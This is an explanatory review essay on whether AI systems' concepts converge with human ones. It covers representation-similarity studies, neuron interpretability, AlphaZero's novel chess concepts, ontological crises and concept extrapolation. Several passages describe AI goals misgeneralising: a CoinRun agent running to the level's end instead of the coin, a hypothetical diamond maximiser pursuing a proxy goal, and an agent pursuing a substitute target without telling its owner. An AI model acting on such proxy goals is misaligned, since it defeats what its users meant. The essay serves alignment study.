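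In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison had changed two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while the measures that did badly are global and depend on distances or similar quantities. The comparison therefore couldn't show whether models differ in the large-scale arrangement of items or only in those quantities.

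To separate the two, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they built a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of 1,023 links that joins all 1,024 items into one network with the smallest total length. They then counted how many links each pair of trees shared. After the same correction for chance, all 204 pairs of models shared significantly more links than unrelated models would, and larger models generally shared more.

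They then made the distances count. Each shared neighbour or link received a weight

w = exp( −|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ )

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and a smaller τ demands closer agreement. The table shows how much of the original score remained. Its second column gives the weight of a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other.

| τ | Weight if lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score remaining | Spanning-tree score remaining |
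|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The advantage of larger models shrank as the test became stricter. If models were converging on the same distances, the larger ones should have kept that advantage. The fall in scores alone proves little, because a stricter test was bound to lower them.

The spanning tree is partly a local measure, because it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. This may partly explain why the tree scores and the neighbour scores had a correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues note that the tree captures only one kind of global structure. Still, both papers found that models share neighbours much more than they share distances.

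This difference could matter for an AI that has to follow instructions. Two models might agree that ripe Camembert is closer to rotten fish than a carrot is, but disagree on how close. If both learned to call anything within a certain distance of rotten fish "spoiled", one might throw out the cheese and the other keep it. Shared neighbours are good evidence that two systems place a concept in roughly the same position, but weaker evidence that they draw the same boundary around it.

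Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, explain this pattern by proposing that a model represents each object as a weighted sum of a few attributes. A banana might be the sum of "yellow", "fruit" and "curved". Models largely agree on which attributes an object has, so they agree on its neighbours, the objects that share many of those attributes. But they weight the attributes differently, so the distances differ. In support, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to extract such attributes from many models, and found that the lists of attributes usually matched better across models than the original representations did.

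They also found that models agree more about common words than about rare ones. Their results suggest that the noise in a word's representation shrinks with the square root of the word's frequency, as statistical error usually does. A word a hundred times rarer would then have ten times as much noise. If this holds for concepts in general, we should expect models to differ most about things they have rarely encountered, and we can learn little about those from a score averaged over ordinary captions.

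### What do single neurons represent?

We can't identify a model's concepts from a pattern of similarities, so some researchers examine individual neurons. Early researchers found a neuron that fired when an image model was shown either a cat's face or a car seen from the front, and many other neurons also seemed to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons because those concepts rarely interfere with each other. If so, a single neuron doesn't correspond to a single concept, and researchers have to train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

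In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence. Almost no neurons were easy to interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. Engineers later improved the design of such networks for reasons other than interpretability. With those improvements and the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. For language models, Cammarata estimates, as a working hypothesis, that about 90% of neurons have one main job, if we count a neuron's positive and negative activity separately.

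A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reported similar findings from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They looked at what a neuron contributes to the model's output, whereas earlier studies had mostly looked at what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" on two seemingly unrelated topics, the author of the fourth Gospel and password-cracking software, because the software is called John the Ripper.

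Not everyone agrees that networks are this clean. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describe neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter for any given word. When they switched off all but the strongest 8% or so of the neurons in the relevant parts of the model they tested, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The pseudonymous author inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models of different sizes needed to stay within the same increase in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. So even if every neuron has a clear meaning, larger models combine many more of them to predict each word.

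If Cammarata is right and most neurons are readable, it still wouldn't follow that the world favours our concepts, because a language model learns from text that people wrote. It could have learned the concept of a wedding from us, as a child does, even if no mind that developed independently would have formed it. This makes no difference to an engineer who only needs the AI to understand the word "wedding", but it matters for Wentworth's hypothesis and for whether future systems that learn less from people will still share our concepts.

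Researchers may also find only the concepts they know how to look for. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, which presents its readings as words, to interpret what neurons contribute. If a neuron tracked something like the nameless factor in Cappelen and Dever's story, which shows up in patients, birds and weather, the lens might return a few loosely related words, and a reader might settle for the nearest human concept. The "John" neuron is a mild case of this problem, since an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention John.

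Researchers can check a description of a neuron by using it to predict when the neuron will fire on new text. Tigges and colleagues test their descriptions this way and find that neurons are largely predictable. A description that predicts well is evidence that we can put the neuron's category into words. Neurons whose descriptions keep failing would be the natural place to look for concepts we lack.

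Even a well-labelled neuron may not pick out quite the same things as the human concept. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons that seemed to represent harmful content and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on human-labelled examples. That training gave the classifiers an advantage, but the result still shows that a neuron can seem to a researcher to represent harmfulness and yet classify many texts differently from the way people do.

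### Concepts that people didn't have

AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, avoids one of these difficulties because it learned by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. If it has human chess concepts, it can't have copied them from people.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that AlphaZero's internal representations came to correspond closely to many of the concepts human players use, although it had never seen a human game. This is some of the better evidence for natural abstraction, but chess is a favourable case because AlphaZero and human players have the same rules, board and goal.

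McGrath and colleagues looked for human concepts in AlphaZero. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that only AlphaZero had. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for some task and contains nothing irrelevant, and they assume that AlphaZero represents each concept as a direction in its internal activity.

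To choose a move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with ones it had explored and rejected. If a concept motivates the preferred plan, there should be more of that concept at each step of the plan than at the same step of the rejected ones. So they searched for a vector v such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

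where z⁺ₜ is AlphaZero's internal activity at step t of the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of a rejected one. Many vectors can satisfy this condition, and they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to involve few neurons. They reversed the inequality for plans that are meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece.

Next they filtered the results, keeping a concept only if they could teach it to another AI that didn't know it by showing that AI examples of the concept in use. The concept also had to seem new to people. To check this, they ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. In two of the later layers, the activity from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions, which suggested that these games contained ideas missing from the human ones. The positions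 in AlphaZero's games were not more varied, so variety in the positions can't explain the difference.

In one example, White has its queen and rooks lined up against a weakened black king. Most players would capture a pawn or piece with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the first row and starts regrouping on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and takes the pressure off the king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues roughly describe the concept behind it as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, though they say it is hard to name without oversimplifying.

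Finally, they turned the concepts into chess puzzles and gave them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The grandmasters first solved puzzles on their own, then studied AlphaZero's moves in examples of the same concepts, and then tried new puzzles. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying the examples than before.

Schut and colleagues describe the study as preliminary and small. It compared only four people before and after, so it is hard to know how much they learned about the particular concepts and how much they just got used to AlphaZero's style. The test for novelty is also indirect. It shows that an idea is rare in grandmasters' games, but a player can understand an idea and decide not to use it.

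The results suggest that AlphaZero's concepts differ from ours but can still be understood. Schut and colleagues say the new concepts often combine familiar ones in ways that go against traditional principles. They suspect that people learn early on which ideas matter in which positions, and that AlphaZero, without those habits, applies ideas more flexibly. The results partly fit both sides of the debate. Yudkowsky expected AI concepts to diverge from ours when they concern possible actions, and these concepts all concern plans. Wentworth expected most human concepts to translate into an AI's ontology, and here at least some of the AI's concepts seem to translate into ours.

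But the method couldn't have found a concept that people are unable to learn. Schut and colleagues discarded every concept they couldn't teach to another AI, and they would have missed any that AlphaZero doesn't represent as a direction. So we can't use the experiment to estimate what share of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond us. It does show that some concepts are new to the best human players and that those players can learn them.

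### Convergence with people

Most studies of convergence compare models with each other. Even perfect agreement between two models wouldn't show that they agree with us. If DeepMind trained a second AlphaZero from scratch, the two programs might well agree on a queen move that no grandmaster would consider.

The models also have more in common than the world they describe. People wrote the text, took the photographs and chose which ones to publish. Huh and colleagues add that AI researchers often want their systems to reason like people and favour designs that suit the available hardware. Models could therefore converge on human-like representations even if very different kinds of intelligence are possible. This would help today's AI systems understand instructions, but it gives less reason to expect human-like representations in an AI built by other means.

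A direct test would compare models with people, and *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives some predictions for such a test. If human brains share the representation on which models are converging, then models should match recordings of brain activity more closely when they are larger, are trained on a wider range of tasks, or handle images as well as text. Such comparisons are useful, but they use the same kind of overall score that can miss a difference over a single concept, as with the contaminated chicken.

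Researchers have tested concepts of value least of all. The evidence on convergence comes mainly from photographs, captions, colours, common words and chess positions. One reviewer asked Huh and colleagues how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and they agreed that their hypothesis needs revising to deal with abstract concepts. Bangachev and colleagues studied common English words, which may well include "fair" and "harm", but they compared models only with each other.

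This gap makes it hard to decide between Wentworth and Yudkowsky, who disagree most about concepts like these. A test that could distinguish their views would have to compare people and models on unfamiliar cases, because a model that has read enough human writing about fairness could agree with people about all the familiar ones.

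## Do AI systems with more human-like concepts act better?

If an AI needs concepts like ours to act correctly, systems with concepts closer to ours should generally act better. Researchers have tested this mostly on models that recognise images, and mostly by measuring accuracy. Some compared existing models, which leaves open whether a model did well because it was similar to people or for some other reason. Others made models more similar to people and measured what changed.

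### Can a little similarity be worse than none?

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, asked how similarity to people affects a model's ability to learn from a few examples. They imagined Alice teaching Bob about an object that only she can see. She can only make comparisons with objects they both know, such as "It's more like a lemon than a plum." Let ε be the probability that such a comparison would come out the other way round in Bob's representation. Each comparison then gives Bob this many bits of useful information:

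C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The minimum number of comparisons he needs is proportional to 1/C. If ε is 0.1, he needs about twice as many as a student who represents everything as Alice does. If ε is 0.4, he needs about 34 times as many, and at 0.5 he can't learn from her at all. But if ε is 1, he learns as fast as the student who matches Alice perfectly, as long as he knows to reverse everything she tells him. Speed of learning therefore follows a U-shaped curve, with its lowest point at ε = 0.5.

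To test this, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision models with over 425,000 judgements of image similarity from 1,200 people. They only observed how similar the models were to people and did not try to change it. They then gave each model between 1 and 80 labelled examples of each of 100 kinds of object. The models most similar to people learned best, and those of middling similarity did worse than the least similar ones. The same pattern appeared when the models had to recognise unusual pictures of familiar things. This table gives the average accuracy of three groups of five models, using one of the paper's three measures of similarity:

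| Pictures | Most similar to people | Middling | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most models | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and statues | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

If the U-shape is real, a single threshold for sufficient similarity could mislead an engineer. A model below the threshold might still do well, and making a model slightly more human-like might make it worse if its concepts are very different from ours. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that high similarity is often sufficient for these abilities but not necessary. They add that where high similarity is impractical, it may be better not to aim for similarity at all.

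However, the theory may not explain the results. In the theory, the dissimilar student who learns quickly reverses nearly all of the teacher's comparisons. A model that had nothing in common with people would still agree with about half of their comparisons by chance, which puts it at the bottom of the U. The least similar models seem unlikely to have been reversing human judgements.

The design of the models may explain how well they learned from few examples better than their similarity to people does. All the BEiT models had very low similarity to people but learned well from few examples. Almost all the MobileNets, a family of compact models, had low to medium similarity and learned poorly. Sucholutsky and Griffiths corrected for accuracy on a standard test, but families of models differ in other ways too. Similarity predicted only about 20% of the variation in how well models learned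 from a single example.

Similarity predicted even less when the new pictures looked unlike the ones used to measure it. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also expect human representations to be unhelpful for tasks that people do badly, such as predicting how proteins fold. AlphaZero is some evidence for this, since it plays chess better than any person and uses some concepts that grandmasters lacked.

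### Learning what people value

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) comes closer to testing action than work on picture recognition, which involves no values. The researchers wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, or no longer taking wine to a friend who has admitted to being a recovering alcoholic. One group of people rated the similarity of pairs of actions, and another rated each action from 0 to 100 for morality and nine other qualities, including honesty and fairness.

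A simple learning program then played a game of 1,000 turns. On each turn it chose one of ten actions and received roughly the average human rating as its reward. It practised on 25 of the actions. Afterwards it had to choose among the other 25 without any feedback. To estimate the ratings of these new actions, ŷ, it used the formula

ŷ = K*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

Here y lists the ratings of the practice actions, K contains the similarities among them, and K* contains their similarities to the new actions. The program in effect gives similar actions similar ratings. Suppose it has learned that people disapprove of refusing your brother a birthday present because he ate the last candy bar. If it treats this as similar to no longer taking wine to the friend, because both involve withholding a gift, it will rate the considerate act too low.

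Wynn and colleagues compared the similarities from 20 language models with people's. The correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. Programs that used more human-like similarities generally earned higher rewards on the new actions. For morality, the correlation between similarity to people and reward was 0.63. It rose to 0.77 when they counted only the similarities in K*, as they had predicted mathematically. The exception was the difficulty of an action, where similarity to people gave no significant benefit on new actions. They suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual.

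They also changed each model's similarities directly, by gradually blending them with people's. This significantly improved every model's results, although we would expect from a U-shaped curve that models starting with little similarity to people would get worse before improving.

Another test compared the human similarities with a deliberately silly alternative, which treated two actions as similar if their descriptions were about the same length. On the new actions, the program made about 18 immoral choices in 1,000 with the human similarities and about 438 with the length-based ones. But when the program was learning compassion, it made about 410 uncompassionate choices in 1,000 even with similarities taken directly from people, so having our concepts, at least in this form, was not enough to learn compassion from 25 examples.

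The human similarity ratings may also already contain some of the values that the program was supposed to learn, because someone may rate theft and fraud as similar partly because both are wrong. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence about whether ordinary concepts such as "gift" help an AI to learn values.

Nine chatbots, including GPT-4, played a text version of the morality game. Their similarity to people correlated only weakly with their rewards (0.10), probably because they had little room to improve. Most averaged less than one immoral choice per game. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so a useful test now would need harder choices.

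More recent work studies moral concepts inside language models using moral foundations theory, which holds that human moral judgement rests on a few innate concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models learn to separate these concerns much as people do, before they are trained as helpful assistants. The researchers also altered the representations of these concerns while a model was running and measured how its moral judgements changed. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) compares the directions that represent different foundations inside a model, which could show, for example, whether the model represents loyalty as closer to authority than to care.

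Altering a representation can show that a model uses it to make judgements. To test whether human-like moral concepts lead to better judgements, researchers would have to make a model's moral concepts more like ours and see whether it behaved better. They have done this kind of experiment for vision.

### Reorganising a vision model

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues trained vision models to organise pictures more as people do (*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, 2024; published in *Nature* in November 2025). Lampinen and Greff, two of the researchers, described the work in a plainer article for Google DeepMind, *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (2025).

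One way to measure how similar a model's concepts are to ours is a game in which a person or a model sees three pictures and picks the odd one out. Shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most vision models pick the cat because they rely more on superficial features like texture and background colour.

Psychologists had already collected 4.7 million answers to such questions from 12,340 people, but the questions covered only 1,854 pictures. Lampinen and Greff explain that a powerful model trained directly on so few pictures overfits to them and forgets many of its earlier skills. The team used a three-step method to avoid this.

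They began by making a "teacher" out of a strong existing model. They left the model itself unchanged and trained only a simple adjustment to its output, x′ = Wx + b, where x is the model's representation of a picture. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the adjusted representations of pictures i and j, the teacher's probability that i and j belong together and k is the odd one out is

P(i, j) = exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)]

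Choosing W and b so that these probabilities matched people's choices, including how uncertain people were, raised the teacher's agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and because people disagree with each other, nothing could score much above 66.7%.

Next, the teacher judged ten million sets of three pictures, drawn from a collection of over a million. Finally, the team trained other models, the "students", to reproduce the teacher's probabilities, with a penalty for changing their original settings too much.

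To test the students, the team asked 473 people to pick the odd one out in new sets of pictures. The table shows how often the models agreed with the majority, from the lowest-scoring model to the highest, and how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| The three pictures | Models before | Models after | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| From three different categories | 35–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
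| All from one category | 41–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | 93–94% | 89% |

Training most changed how the models related broad categories. One model had placed lizards close to plants and fruit with similar colours, textures or backgrounds, but after training it placed them close to other animals. Before training, the similarities in the least human-like model had a correlation of only 0.04 with people's on one test, which is too close to zero to be the reversal that would explain a U-shape.

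The students also got better at other tasks. Given a single labelled picture of each category, they classified new pictures more accurately in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. One model's accuracy at recognising breeds of pet rose to 2.7 times its previous level. All the models improved on tests where, for example, they learned "dog" from some breeds and had to recognise other breeds as dogs. On photographs that most models misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

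Models that were already strong gained less. Versions of SigLIP, the teacher model, got slightly worse at recognising corrupted pictures and artistic renditions. Its successor, SigLIP 2, changed little or got worse on tests with unusual pictures.

A control experiment by Muttenthaler and colleagues suggests that most of the improvement in learning from a single example came from copying a strong model. They trained another set of students with the original teacher, which had not been adjusted to match people, and these students made most of the same gains. The human judgements added a smaller but fairly consistent benefit, with students of the adjusted teacher doing better in 80 of 110 comparisons. The judgements may have mattered more for tasks such as recognising unfamiliar breeds, since on one such test some students did better than their own teacher.

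The tests also favored human-like concepts, because people had chosen the categories and a model that groups pictures as people do would probably learn them more easily. The result is therefore relevant to an AI that has to follow human instructions, but it doesn't show that human concepts are better in general.

Newer general-purpose models may need less of this training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, agreed with the majority on 61.3% of the sets with three different categories, almost as often as one person did. Google had not trained it on the teacher's judgements. The specially trained students still agreed with the majority more often, at 66% to 69%.

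### Mistakes within a category and across categories

An accuracy score gives all mistakes the same weight. University of Richmond Magazine gives the example of a hairless cat. An AI that relies on surface texture might mistake it for an elephant, and one that relies on shape for a tiger. Both are wrong, but the second mistake is easier for people to understand. Similarly, a self-driving car that mistakes a truck for a bus will probably still act correctly, but one that mistakes a truck for the sky might drive into it.

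Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024), in *Abstraction Alignment*, developed a way to distinguish such mistakes. They start with a hierarchy of human categories, in which oaks and maples are trees, for example, and add up a model's probabilities within each category. Suppose a model is 60% sure that a picture shows a maple and gives 20% each to oak and pine. Its uncertainty about the species is 1.37 bits, but it is certain that the picture shows a tree. If it instead divides the same percentages among an elephant, a mushroom and a bus, moving up to broader categories removes none of its uncertainty. The model's confusions fit the human hierarchy better when moving up a level removes more of its uncertainty.

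They applied this, without changing the model, to a small vision model that could recognise 100 kinds of object with 67.7% accuracy. In nearly half of its decisions, the model was confident of the object or at least its broader category, and these decisions accounted for only 18% of its mistakes. In almost a quarter, its confidence was spread across four or more unrelated categories, and these decisions accounted for half of its mistakes. So the model's mistakes usually crossed human categories, which its overall accuracy would not reveal.

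A mistake within a category can be more dangerous than a mistake between categories. If a foraging app identifies a death cap as an edible mushroom, it has the right category, but its user may die. Mistaking the death cap for an umbrella would do less harm. A hierarchy of categories designed for another purpose may not reflect how serious a mistake is.

Sometimes the human categories fit the task badly. For one picture, the model divided its probability among shark, whale and dolphin, which counted as crossing categories because sharks are fish and the others are mammals. But the three look alike in tiny, blurry pictures, and Boggust and colleagues suggest changing the categories if only appearance matters. A lifeguard would still want to keep sharks separate from whales and dolphins. When medical coding experts used the same method on hospital records, they found that some of the problems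 were in the official classification of diseases, and the World Health Organization has since corrected some of these.

The method could also help an AI decide what to do when it is unsure. One language model was asked to name the profession of a person called Push Button. It answered "photographer" instead of "composer", but all the professions it considered were kinds of artist, so "artist" would have been correct. A researcher who tried the method proposed that a model should give the most specific answer it is confident of. Similarly, a self-driving car could brake for "something in the road" before identifying it.

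None of this requires the AI to reach its answers as a person would. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, argue that people and AI can work together effectively as long as the AI's output fits human concepts. On that view, a vision model could represent lizards as similar to fruit, provided that it still labelled them lizards and a robot using it didn't treat them as food. But we can check outputs only on the cases we think to test. Human-like representations would be most valuable in the other cases, and the experiments so far give only modest evidence that they help there.

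## What happens to a goal when the AI's model of the world is replaced?

An AI's concepts could match ours when it starts work and stop matching later, because it keeps learning. Suppose its goal refers to things in its world model, and it then adopts a better model that doesn't contain them. It can no longer tell which outcomes satisfy the goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. The paper's first example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then learns quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms.

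### The diamond maximiser

Yudkowsky's *Ontology identification problem*, published on Arbital, describes a machine whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. He chose diamond because we can define its amount exactly, as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms, so nobody has to explain anything as difficult as happiness. The machine also has unlimited computing power, so it can't fail for lack of speed.

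Suppose the AI's programmers know about atoms but not nuclei, and build a world model in which atoms are the basic objects. Each atom has a number for its type, such as 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The goal is a short piece of code that counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects.

Later the machine sees the results of experiments in nuclear physics. If it can consider only universes built from basic atoms, its simplest explanation is that it lives inside an enormous computer, itself built from basic atoms, which simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to its camera. The machine would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation. Yudkowsky says it isn't obvious what that would lead it to do.

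Letting the machine's model of the world include nuclei doesn't help if its goal stays the same. A universe of protons, neutrons and electrons contains no type-6 objects, so the count is zero whatever the machine does. The machine compares two actions by adding up their value in each possible universe, weighted by probability, so a universe where both score zero doesn't affect its choice. Only universes with basic carbon atoms can affect it, however improbable they are, so the machine behaves just like one whose model can't include nuclei.

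A chemist would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, along with its electrons, and go on counting. Yudkowsky called this step "utility rebinding" and wrote that nobody had proposed a formula for it. The step looks easy only because we know the answer. The programmers couldn't have written "six protons" into the code beforehand, so they would have needed a general rule for finding carbon in a model they hadn't foreseen.

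The new model also raises questions that the old goal didn't cover. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The programmers never distinguished the two, so their definition doesn't settle whether the machine should count carbon-14. Yudkowsky compares this to deciding how much we should care about chimpanzees. Once we know that minds have parts, we have to decide how to value an animal that has only some of the parts of a human mind.

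The machine could ask its programmers, but if its code also defines a programmer as a certain arrangement of basic atoms, it will first have to find them in its new model. Yudkowsky suggests that it might identify them as whatever caused its code to exist. It might find diamond by looking for the cause of pictures of diamonds, or for something bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedron. Either search could turn up several candidates, and he would want the machine to ask which one people meant.

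Problems would also probably start before the AI discovered new physics. A realistic machine would model the world at several levels, using wings to think about flight and atoms to think about chemistry. It might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it learned anything new about what they are made of.

A commenter on the Arbital page objected that the whole problem comes from writing the goal by hand. The commenter argued that if a machine learns from its perceptions what "programmer" refers to, it can use the same method again when its model of physics changes. This serious objection fits present AI systems better than the story does, because they learn what words mean from examples. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* proposes training an AI to produce many diamonds, but not necessarily as many as possible. In the discussion of *contra shard theory in the context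 of the diamond maximizer*, a critic expects such training to produce goals about glittering things, or about being near diamonds. A defender replies that the AI might acquire these goals in addition to the intended one, and that fairly simple measures could plausibly fix the problem.

Learning from examples avoids the mistake of counting objects that don't exist. But it doesn't settle whether diamond made of carbon-14 should count as diamond, because any set of example diamonds contains almost no carbon-14. The examples fit equally well with a concept that includes carbon-14 and one that excludes it.

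Trained systems can also have world models to replace. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues that an agent able to pursue a wide enough range of new goals must have learned one. Pärnpuu's *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) described the problem as having little practical importance so far, because programmers could adjust a system by hand. Some agents now write their own ontologies. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes one, built for the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, that records the objects it has found, with their types and relations, and a set of candidate goals. If the agent revised the types, it would have to revise any goal that mentioned them.

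### Translating the old goal

De Blanc proposed a method for carrying a goal over to a new model. Call the old ontology O₀ and the new one O₁. The agent has a utility function U, which gives each state in O₀ a value. De Blanc constructs a map φ that takes each state in O₁ to a probability distribution over the states in O₀. The value of a new state s is then the average value of the old states it might correspond to:

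(U∘φ)(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U(o)

This resembles the mapping from an AI's concepts to ours, except that the agent's own earlier model takes our place.

De Blanc chooses φ using bisimulation, an idea from computer science in which two models can each simulate the other. This requires a second map, φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, though it need not be an exact inverse. The agent translates a new state into the old model, uses that model to predict the result of an action, and translates the prediction back. If the maps are good, this prediction will be close to the one the agent gets directly from the new model.

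He measures the difference between two predictions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero when they are the same and grows as Q gives less probability to what P expects. If T^x contains the probabilities of moving between states after action x, and A contains the probabilities of what the agent will see in each state, the best maps are those that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

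(The formula in the paper has an extra matrix in each of the terms with A, which can't be right because the dimensions don't fit. This version follows de Blanc's description in words.)

His example is an agent in a corridor. It believes that the corridor has four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that there are five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps, improved them step by step, and found this φ as the best of ten runs:

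| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model |
|---|---|
| Left end | Left end |
| Second | Second |
| Middle | Second or third, about 50% each |
| Fourth | Third |
| Right end | Right end |

The translated goal gives the right end a value of 1 and every other square 0, as most people would expect.

The match is less exact in the middle of the corridor. An agent that steps right from the middle square always lands on the fourth, but predicting that step through the old model gives the fourth square a probability of only 0.36 and the right end about 0.50. That error adds about 1.5 bits to the total that the program minimises. De Blanc remarks that the agent can nearly recover its position after translating it into the other model and back. This is true at the ends, but an agent in the middle square gets "middle" back only 28% of the time.

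Suppose the original goal had been to stand on the third of the four squares. The same φ gives the middle square a value of about 0.5 and the fourth square a value of 1, so the agent would go to the fourth. That is correct if its owner wanted it one step from the right end, perhaps to guard a door there, but wrong if she wanted it two steps from the left end. The method cannot distinguish these cases because it chooses φ without considering what anyone values or why. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, argues that writers on the subject usually pick examples where the right resolution is fairly obvious. De Blanc's corridor is one of these, but moving the goal by one square makes the right resolution less obvious.

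The method can also mix up two old states that play exactly the same part in the old model. For example, the model might distinguish a real diamond from a perfect fake but predict that they look and behave exactly alike. Swapping them in φ wouldn't change the total, so the agent could guard the fake.

De Blanc's method has more trouble when nothing in the new model corresponds to the goal. Pärnpuu gives the example of an agent that is told to find someone's sister and learns that the person has no sister. De Blanc's φ has to match each new state to some mixture of old ones, and has no way to express "none of these". If no new state matches the old state "sister found", every state has the same value and the agent has no reason to do anything. If "cousin found" matches it best, the agent sets off to find a cousin. Either way, it doesn't tell its owner that the task was based on a mistake.

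De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too long for large ones, and assumes the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. He hoped others would find a better one.

### When the features of a concept come apart

Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, including Stuart Armstrong, argue in *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) that every human concept outside mathematics refers to a collection of features that usually occur together. They call it "model splintering" when those features stop occurring together, as happened with a stopped heart and permanent death once surgeons could restart hearts. Concept extrapolation means extending the concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

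One example is CoinRun, a video game in which an AI earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end were the same goal. When researchers moved the coin, the AI tended to ignore it and run to the right-hand end anyway. In a medical example, a system that seemed to detect collapsed lungs was really detecting the chest drains doctors use to treat them, so it was useless for finding patients who still needed treatment.

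Unlike the diamond maximiser, whose world model changed while the diamonds stayed the same, the AI in these cases did not need a new model when the coin moved. An engineer might prevent this kind of failure by training on more varied levels, but the programmers could not have learned about protons from any variety of diamonds. In both kinds of failure, several new goals agree with the old one on all the old cases and disagree on new ones.

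Armstrong has suggested that an AI should keep all the reasonably simple goals that fit its earlier cases, and act cautiously or ask someone when those goals recommend different actions. In CoinRun, the AI would notice that it had two possible goals as soon as the coin moved. This seems more promising than picking one translation automatically, as de Blanc's method does. But it works only if the right goal is among the candidates, and it wouldn't be if the AI had never represented the coin as a separate object.

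Asking people what they meant also works better when they already have an answer. The designers of CoinRun know that they meant the coin, but a jeweller who asked for diamonds has probably never wondered about carbon-14, so her answer would be a new decision rather than a report of what she had meant. Franklin and colleagues compare this to how parliaments often have to clarify a legal concept when something new comes up. They recommend that developers keep retraining AI systems on new data after release, but give no procedure for deciding which extension of a concept preserves the most meaning.

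### Finding out that a concept is missing

It would help to know whether an ontology lacks a concept before relying on it for a goal. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test, illustrated by a traveller who believes that the earth is flat and tracks her distances to the North and South Poles. She expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks, but when she dives into the ocean, both shrink. The sign that she lacks a concept, in this case depth, is that two familiar concepts stop being related in the way she expects.

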